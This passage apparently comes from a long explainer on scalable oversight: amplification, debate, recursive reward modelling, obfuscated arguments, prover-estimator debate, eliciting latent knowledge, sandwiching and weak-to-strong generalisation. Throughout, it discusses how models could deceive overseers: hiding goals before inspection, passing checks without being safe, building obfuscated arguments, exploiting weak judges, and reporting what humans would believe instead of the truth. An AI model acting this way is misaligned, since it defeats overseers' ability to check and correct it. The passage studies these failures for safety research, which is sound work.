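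Developers can change most of these features. They can train amplification's Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, which adds competition, or train debaters on statements written by people, which adds imitation. Christiano expected to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run. In that version of amplification, the model writes two answers, a person chooses the better one with help from copies of the model, and training favours the kind of answer the person chose. The copies' answers to subquestions are trained the same way. This is very close to debate, but the copies don't defend either of the original answers.

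### A plan that survives every criticism

Recursive reward modelling can take the same form. In Leike's example of a plan, *x*, and its largest weakness, *y*, let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that the person still accepts the plan. The planning agent is looking for a plan that makes this formula true:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

In words, there is a plan that the person would accept after hearing any possible criticism. This has the same form as a debate with two statements. A third agent could help the person judge the criticism, for example by showing that a warning about floods relies on an outdated map. This adds another "there is" to the formula, and each further level adds another quantifier. Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests the method could cover a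 very wide range of tasks.

Christiano called the analogy loose, because training doesn't find the best possible plan or criticism at each step. Leike added that real judgements need not be yes or no, that the person is more closely involved than in debate, and that the work doesn't have to be text. The formula also fits some of the assistants in recursive reward modelling better than others. It fits a critic, which looks for a weakness that would make the plan fail, better than an assistant that summarises a novel's plot, which isn't looking for weaknesses.

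### One transit question, three methods

Suppose a city has to choose between a tunnel and a tram line, and the tunnel's budget leaves out the cost of moving a water main.

In amplification, the missing cost comes up only if someone asks a question that leads to it, such as how this tunnel differs from the tunnels used to estimate its price. If nobody asks one, the team's recommendation ignores the water main, and the model learns to make the same mistake.

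In debate, Alice argues for the tunnel and Bob for the tram. Bob says the tunnel's budget omits the water main and shows the judge where it crosses the route. Alice might reply that the builder's contract already covers the work and quote the clause. The judge then has to read one clause instead of two full designs. If the clause doesn't cover the water main, Bob probably wins, and training makes this kind of objection more likely.

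In recursive reward modelling, an agent writes a report recommending one of the designs. Assistants check its costs, passenger forecasts and risks, and the person rates the report after reading their findings. An assistant that checks underground work could find the missing cost. If no assistant checks that work, the agent may learn that omitting such costs makes a report more attractive.

| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
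|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task? | A person, or a model that imitates the person | The debaters, by choosing what to dispute | The user, possibly with an assistant's help; only the evaluation is split |
| Who judges? | The person combines the answers but gives no separate verdict | A person, or a reward model that predicts the person's verdict | The user, helped by assistants; a reward model learns from these judgements |
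| What is trained? | The answering model and the model that imitates the person | The debaters and the reward model | The agent, its reward model and the assistants |
| What does training favour? | Matching the team's answer | Winning the debate | A high score from the reward model |
| How could the missing cost emerge? | Someone asks the right subquestion | The opponent points it out | An assistant reports it |

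### Would debate and amplification succeed or fail together?

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano said that he and Irving considered debate and amplification nearly equivalent, in the sense that "probably either they will both work or neither will". He took this as a reason for optimism about the research questions the two proposals share.

The claim has some support. Debate assumes that, with a human judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Basic amplification, in which people ask the questions and judge the answers, assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie. Both methods fail if people can't recognise a sound argument even with help. Both could also produce a model that behaves well during training but has a hidden goal.

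Dai raised a further problem for all three proposals. People may judge well in familiar situations but badly in the new ones a very capable AI system could create. Leike agreed that this was important but said it was outside the scope of DeepMind's paper, which concentrated on aligning one agent with one user. Dai answered that it is hard even to define what it means to align an agent with a user without understanding how people become unreliable.

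The basic versions could still produce different results. Dai gave the example of designing a strong cipher, which includes trying to break it. A debate judge only has to recognise a successful attack, whereas in amplification by imitation the person seems to need enough expertise to split the search for an attack into useful steps.

Christiano disagreed, because amplification can copy reinforcement learning. The person gives the whole task to two copies of the model, generates a third solution at random, and keeps the best of the three. Over many rounds, this can produce better solutions to a task such as breaking ciphers, even if the person doesn't know how to do it. But Christiano warned that this is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it keeps whatever looks best to the evaluator. He wanted to split the task in a way that avoided this danger.

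This exchange supports a weaker claim than Christiano's: developers can give amplification much of debate's power, but they then take on much of debate's risk. A cautious version of amplification that only imitates people might be safe but too weak to be useful, while debate might be powerful but reward manipulation. Christiano's claim is more convincing for the versions he expected developers to use eventually, which would combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Irving and colleagues themselves describe the equivalence as "far from exact".

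If Christiano was right, having both proposals is also less of a safeguard against one failing than it seems. Suppose each has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 51% if their outcomes are independent, but only 30% if they always succeed or fail together. This was why Dai was disappointed with DeepMind's agenda.

### Hubinger's comparison of combined proposals

By May 2020, Hubinger was treating the proposals as parts that developers could combine. Most of his 11 designs pair a training method with a way of checking for hidden goals. He warned that the original researchers might not endorse his versions, and he judged each design on four questions:

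- Outer alignment: if the model really pursued the objective it was trained on, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues this objective rather than another?
- Training competitiveness: could a leading developer afford the method without losing its lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI?

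Hubinger described recursive reward modelling as amplification with a different distillation step. By his analysis, a model that imitates the team would, with unlimited training, approach HCH, the endless tree of people consulting one another. If the model is instead trained on the team's approval, people in the tree alternate with models that maximise approval. Recursive reward modelling gives a similar tree, in which each model maximises a learned reward.

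He found HCH the easiest to analyse because people do all the thinking in it. The other two trees could contain useful ideas that no person would have had, but also bad ideas that sound convincing. Recursive reward modelling might also produce models that plan further ahead. If those models aimed for different final outcomes, they might compete for control of the tree, making the system less safe and less useful.

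The result of unlimited training in debate depends on which strategy wins most often. Hubinger considered it an open question whether honesty would be that strategy, since a true position with many parts may be harder to defend than a simple false one. In his version, the second debater has to defend the second most likely answer, so it must make arguments it doesn't believe. This makes it difficult to train debaters never to deceive.

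Debate had the strongest theoretical result. If debaters can question earlier versions of their opponents, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems where checking a solution may take exponential time. For recursive reward modelling and approval-based amplification, Hubinger cited only the smaller class NP. He added that the difference might be very small in practice, because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

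Hubinger also compared two ways for an amplified overseer to check a model. The overseer can inspect the model occasionally, but the model may learn to hide its goals before an inspection. Developers can instead train the model to satisfy the overseer throughout, which might prevent deception from developing but might also teach the model to pass the check without being safe. He suggested checking for something simpler than honesty, such as whether the model chooses answers by a fixed standard instead of by their later consequences.

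One of Hubinger's designs combines amplification with a game such as debate. The model learns to imitate the team and is also rewarded when its answers help the team do well in the game. Towards the end of training, developers can gradually shift all the weight to imitation, in which case unlimited training leads to HCH, or to the reward, in which case it leads to whatever strategy wins. He expected imitation to be the better choice in most cases because HCH is easier to understand. But real training is finite, so a model could keep habits it learned from the reward even after all the weight had moved to imitation.

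## Arguments whose flaws neither debater can find

Debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested this with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* (2020) why human debates can stand in for AI ones. A physicist who earns more for answers that look good to a layperson has an incentive to give lazy or wrong answers, and so does a model with superhuman knowledge of physics that is rewarded the same way. If some set of rules rewards human experts for being honest, similar rules might work in training.

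### Debates about physics puzzles

Two debaters who understood a problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

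At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the results, often in a hurry. The team then switched to clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers decided that a small improvement over an unaided judge wouldn't be enough, because in theory honesty should have a systematic advantage. They wanted judges to reach the correct verdict more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read each debate.

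They then ran debates, looked for the tactic that had let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to stop it. The table includes later changes that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020).

| What the dishonest debater did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones | Debaters list separate claims and object to each other's. Each round covers one disputed point, and the last round decides the debate. |
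| Split the problem in a misleading way and left the honest debater to attack it | Both debaters present a case at the same time, and both attack. |
| Made true claims that together suggested something false | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support. |
| Used one phrase in two senses | Debaters can cross-examine each other. |
| Returned to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of its score. |
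| Claimed to be 99.99% sure when 98% was right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning. |

The last tactic works because the overconfident claim looks better whenever the event happens, which is 98% of the time. A logarithmic scoring rule removes the advantage by penalising confident mistakes heavily. On average, the honest debater loses about 0.10 points and the overconfident one about 0.18.

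The team also began to screen its judges. Each judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly, but get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

### Cross-examination

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "Its displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone, which does increase, or by the ice and air together, which doesn't. The dishonest debater switched to the first meaning when the honest one denied that the displacement increased, and to the second when the honest one denied that the tub would overflow. Explaining this trick in 250 characters to someone who didn't know the physics rarely worked.

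Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers "the ice alone", the overflow no longer follows, and if it answers "the ice and the air", the displacement hasn't increased. If several copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it.

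The researchers couldn't copy their human debaters the way developers can copy an AI system, so they let people replay the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the opponent. This required some good faith. They also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but worried that it might make training unstable. A dishonest debater would want its answers to be unpredictable to its opponent but the same across its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no private way to agree on one. The game may have no equilibrium for training to converge to.

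### One false step in a hundred

Barnes ran into a different problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

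Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it. Repeatedly halving the argument, as in the debate about counting primes, doesn't help, because Bob would have to guess the right half about seven times in a row, a chance of 1 in 128. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have a 50% chance of finding the error, or 5,000 steps if the argument had 10,000. Alice would win about 99 out of 100 such debates, so training would teach her to argue this way.

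These arguments are easy to construct. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a related statement that has an even chance of being true. Alice makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, one of which is false. She doesn't know which, so cross-examination can't make her reveal it.

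A similar case involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know isn't prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could always identify a false one would be able to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that searching for factors is much harder than checking a short proof that they exist. The physics problems worried them more, because they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying and found no feature that distinguished these arguments from sound ones. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could spot the mistakes, so the flaws may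 be easier to find than they seemed.

### Why the judge can't reject every such argument

If the judge rejected every long argument that the opponent insisted contained a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat sound arguments by making the same claim. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater defend it, the other say it contains a mistake, and a sample step that is almost certainly correct.

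| Judge's rule for a 100-step argument | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one false step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the one step that Bob challenges is false | 100% | 99% |
| Reject if Bob says there is a mistake somewhere | 0% | 0% |
| Check 50 random steps | 100% | 50% |
| Check every step | 100% | 0% |

Only the last rule separates the two kinds of argument, but using it loses the efficiency that made debate attractive. The table also assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest physics arguments, they had about 30 claims before expanding even half of an argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which the two thought was probably unreasonable.

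An honest expert may suspect that an argument is wrong but be unable to explain why. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy, without a reason that a layperson could check. Requiring debaters to give the reasoning they actually used wouldn't solve this, because honest experts also use shortcuts and would have to justify each one at length.

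Barnes and Christiano therefore gave up the hope that debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring small parts of it. They thought debate could be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. In complexity theory, this restriction reduces debate from NEXP to MA, the class of problems whose solutions have a proof short enough to write out and check quickly using some randomness.

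Amplification has the same difficulty, even though nobody on the team is trying to win. Suppose a person asks one copy of a model whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X, and another copy whether it has one above X. Both search, find nothing and answer no. The person wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the next model learns this answer. As Barnes pointed out in the comments on the post, the problem arises whenever people split a question into subquestions the model can't answer. People can't always tell a bad tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it.

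### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theorem about debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, published in 2023 by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, removed this assumption for the honest side. In its version, the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem directly, while the dishonest one can use any amount. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because the judge's work is also limited.

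If the task comes with fixed instructions, the simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down everything she does.
2. Bob reads this record and names a step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

For a task with *T* steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. A company could, for example, train a model to write long contracts while showing a lawyer only a few sentences of each.

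A second protocol allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and asks for a review that leaves out badly designed studies. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study. Alice wins if the share who agree it has a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

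Under this protocol, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it does depend on *K*, which measures how much a small change in people's judgements can affect the final answer. With the protocol's constants and *K* = 1, settling one disputed judgement still takes about 20 million samples. Proofs of this kind often use far larger constants than practice requires, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the required resources grow than for estimating them.

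Obfuscation doesn't work here because Alice must write out every step and Bob has time to read them all. But this requires a complete argument that people could check and that Alice can write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that this may be impossible even when a model's own reasoning is short, because spelling out each step for people can make it vastly longer. When Brown-Cohen presented the work, he listed obfuscated arguments in his slides as a problem for the future.

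### Prover-estimator debate

Two years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to debates in which Alice writes out only the parts that matter, but changed Bob's job. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

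In the 100-step example, Bob can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the judge finds the step true, she gains 0.01, and if the judge finds it false, she loses 0.99. Her average gain over the hundred steps is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.01 - 1 \times 0.99}{100} = 0$$

She could profit only by knowing where the mistake was, and she doesn't know that either.

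The full protocol takes several rounds:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, about right or too low. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
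4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the claim they support is true. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

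If Bob lies about the main claim and keeps his later estimates consistent with the lie, the person catches him at the end. If he corrects his later estimates instead, Alice earns a reward for the inconsistency. In both cases, an honest Alice recovers more than she lost in earlier rounds, because rewards grow from round to round.

Suppose Alice splits claims *d* times, and let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

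- Completeness: if Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below *P*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here *P* is the proportion of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. With ρ = 4 and three splits, her average reward is at least 1/256 if she answers honestly and at most about 1/512 if she answers only half the questions correctly. The judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

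Bob also needs more computation than Alice. If she makes *q* subclaims at a time, the limit on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so she has to make only a few at a time. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to train him, because it constructs his estimates using the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her latest strategy.

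### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then however those errors are related:

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 must be mistaken to remove the majority. In the worst case, exactly ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong. Each then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, if exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 100.

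If the designers set ρ to 4, Bob can defeat a sound 100-step proof with the same estimates he used against the obfuscated one. He says that each step is 99% likely to be right and that the conclusion is false. Every step is true, so each estimate is off by only one percentage point, and Alice gains very little by pointing this out. Setting ρ to 100 protects her, but with a single split it lowers her guaranteed payoff from 1/16 to 1/10,000, which leaves almost no signal to train on.

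Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments, whether or not they are sound. It doesn't give judges a way to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, which was the difficulty Barnes and Christiano described. Rejecting unstable arguments loses some correct answers but doesn't reward false ones. It also gives Alice a reason to look for a more stable argument, such as a set of software tests that together provide good evidence even if some of them are unreliable.

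The protocol's value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific conclusions drawn from many noisy studies might have them, while mathematical proofs usually won't be stable. Software can check formal proofs step by step, so developers could handle those separately. The physics arguments from 2020 are harder because, like proofs, they depended on many necessary steps, but they weren't formal mathematics.

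A revision of the paper in July 2026 corrected an error in its main theorem. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability that one subclaim is true given the others. The new definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Criticism and further theory in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also describes prover-estimator debate as a solution only for problems that people can split in a sufficiently stable way. It proposes a protocol that it calls instance-optimal, a term for methods that use close to as few resources as possible on each individual problem, not just on the hardest ones.

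The early theorems all assume that the AI system can already solve the problem, and address only whether it can convince a person. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on learning instead. This criticism is fair in the case of prover-estimator debate, whose proof relies on an estimator, Bob, that nobody has shown how to train.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, make only honest statements and still use the transcript to reveal information it shouldn't. For instance, a debater reviewing a company's software might truthfully quote a password to support its case.

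Training AI debaters in practice may also need strict rules, as the debates between people did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments in which a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger model. The researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Tighter restrictions make exploitation harder but leave less room for a full explanation.

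### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a perfect debate protocol can only bring out knowledge that someone can put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguished between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by recognising patterns in data. They thought experts are justified in being 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson one step at a time. A model trained on huge amounts of data might have even more of this pattern-based knowledge.

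In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, addressed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage still looks good. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because it needs information about the picture to predict the footage correctly.

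The developers want to train a "reporter", a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on simple cases where people know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor knows about the diamond and reports it.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

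The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the footage fools people, and developers can't label those cases correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the direct translator instead of the human simulator.

The researchers proposed a training method, then looked for any plausible situation in which it would produce the human simulator. One method they considered was favouring simpler reporters, but simulating a person might be simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, especially if the predictor represents the world very differently from how people do. Favouring reporters that need less computation could fail for a similar reason.

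Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered giving people AI assistants, as in amplification and debate, to help them understand the vault better and label harder cases. This works if people and their assistants can discover everything relevant the predictor has learned. But training might find useful patterns faster than people could discover and explain them through science. The predictor could then internally represent the diamond as gone when nobody, even with assistance, could work that out from the evidence. They found no training method that worked in every situation they could imagine.

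## Sandwiching: testing oversight before models surpass experts

Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not check their reporter on the cases that mattered most, because nobody could label those cases. Experiments on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling have the same problem. Suppose two AI debaters convince a city official that a transit plan is sound. If nobody can judge the plan independently, nobody can tell whether the debate led the official to the truth or only made the official more confident.

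*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the practical question of what people should do when a system trained with such a method seems to be misbehaving. The system may really be misbehaving, or it may have noticed something they missed.

Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had proposed sandwiching earlier in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She suggested testing oversight on tasks where a model is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than experts, who can still check its answers.

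### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's main example was getting health advice from GPT-3. The model had learned from so much medical text that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But its training had taught it to continue any text plausibly, so it tended to write like a random internet user. Someone with little medical knowledge would have to get the model to give its best advice, and work out whether it had done so.

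She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which no simple program can score. Go doesn't qualify, because the rules already determine who won.

A sandwiching project has three stages:

1. Experts train a model on the task with their own demonstrations and feedback, which shows what it can do under good supervision.
2. People without the expertise try to train the model equally well, using any help except the experts'.
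3. The experts compare the results.

For example, people who can't program could train a model to write code, or people who speak only English could train one to translate into French. Cotra expected them to need some combination of AI assistants, explanations from the model, better ways to select and train people, and ways to split the problem among many people, as in HCH. Researchers could therefore use sandwiching to compare most of the 2018 proposals on the same task.

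She also wanted methods that would work in any field and wouldn't need much more human effort if the model were 10 or 100 times larger. No published work had met the stricter version of her challenge. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, for instance, people could judge the model's summaries without help.

In the post's comments, one reader insisted that the experts, and any data from them, had to stay out of the non-experts' training process completely. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more. Without that rule, researchers could train the model on a collection of expert medical advice, which would not test oversight.

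A commenter in the same discussion made a more pessimistic comparison, to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not how to write it, and has to rely on someone who knows contract law but not what the owner wants. An owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually get a better contract. Companies have had this problem for centuries without solving it, and the commenter saw no reason to expect an easy solution for AI. An overseer does have some options that the owner lacks, though, such as putting the same question to twenty copies of an AI, none of which remembers the earlier conversations.

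Cotra acknowledged that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well during testing and turns against people later. She thought smaller cases of this behaviour would probably appear first, and that researchers who had trained models on fuzzy tasks would be well placed to study them.

### The two loops

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic turned the proposal into a research plan with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying to align a model until they are convinced that it works, and experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight method and repeat the process.

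The aim is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without correction from the experts. Once models surpass every expert, there will be nobody to correct the non-experts if they stop too early.

The plan also needs a way to distinguish a misaligned model from one that lacks the ability. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples or some further training, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone just asks it to do the task.

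### Exam questions and stories

Their own experiment was much simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, not train it or look inside it, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers:

- MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions at levels from high school to professional qualifications. Many require specialist knowledge that most people don't have.
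- QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they couldn't read the whole story.

The time limit makes people into temporary non-experts, which is convenient because anyone with enough time can check the answer.

The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. It often made mistakes. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

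| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Combined vote of people alone | 66% | 50% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, choosing from 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

More confident people counted for more in the combined votes. People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but still fell short of the experts.

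The participants worked out their own ways of handling an unreliable assistant. On MMLU they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked whether each of the four answers was true, starting a new conversation each time so that the model couldn't see what it had said before. If it called two incompatible answers true, they knew something was wrong. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. The model was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, and sometimes invented details.

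### What the experiment left out

The experiment showed that participants could produce better labels with help, but nobody trained a model on those labels to see whether it would become more reliable. Saunders and colleagues did not test this either in their study of AI-written criticisms.

The assistant also wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Restarting a conversation exposes random mistakes because they change from one attempt to the next, but a deceptive model could defend the same wrong answer every time. Bowman and colleagues suggested debate as a harder test because it can require a model to defend a wrong answer. Later researchers ran such debates on QuALITY.

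Even with a well-meaning assistant, people were often sure of wrong answers. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. About 16 of the group's 22 mistakes were therefore made at 99% confidence. This is a serious problem for sandwiching, which requires non-experts to recognise when their method has become reliable enough.

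The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. This helped them find good strategies, but it doesn't seem to have taught them much about the material, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The researchers excluded one participant from each task for doing too well alone, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They didn't fit the role of non-experts, but leaving them out made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help. A score of 78% on only 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points.

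MMLU was also a weak example of sandwiching. The model alone did no better than one person alone, and its best result only equalled the combined vote of unaided people. The improvement came from people and the model working together with different strengths. QuALITY is closer to what Cotra had in mind, because the model clearly did better than people who had five minutes.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

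A year later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) criticised this line of research in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wrote that most earlier work either stuck to theory and toy problems or had people supervise existing models, which avoids the main difficulties of supervising superhuman ones. They included Bowman and colleagues' experiment and Saunders and colleagues' study in the second group.

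They replaced the non-expert with a small model and the model under supervision with a much larger one:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task. It becomes the weak supervisor, and it labels new examples, with mistakes.
2. They train a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which shows what the large model can do with good supervision.

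A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would copy the mistakes too. But a large model may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, in which case the labels only need to indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

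Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than the small model that supervised it, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling model despite the bad labels.

The same formula can be roughly applied to the Anthropic experiment, with the score of people working alone as the lower score and the expert score as the upper one. By this measure, individual participants who used the model recovered about 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

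Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Typically about half when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the most unequal pair |
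| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

With intermediate models, each model labels examples for a slightly larger one, much as each round of iterated amplification trains the next model. This helped in chess, where large jumps in model size worked badly, but it helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on preferences.

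Rewarding confidence lets the student's answers differ from its supervisor's. Without this reward, students often reproduced the supervisor's mistakes, especially if training went on too long.

The third row matters most for alignment because reward models in RLHF predict preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They didn't use their improved reward models to train another model, so they couldn't tell whether the gains would persist under strong optimisation.

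### When the student can predict its supervisor

The encouraging results may depend on the student being bad at predicting its supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did. But a superhuman model trained on huge amounts of human writing might be very good at predicting human mistakes, like the human simulator in the diamond example.

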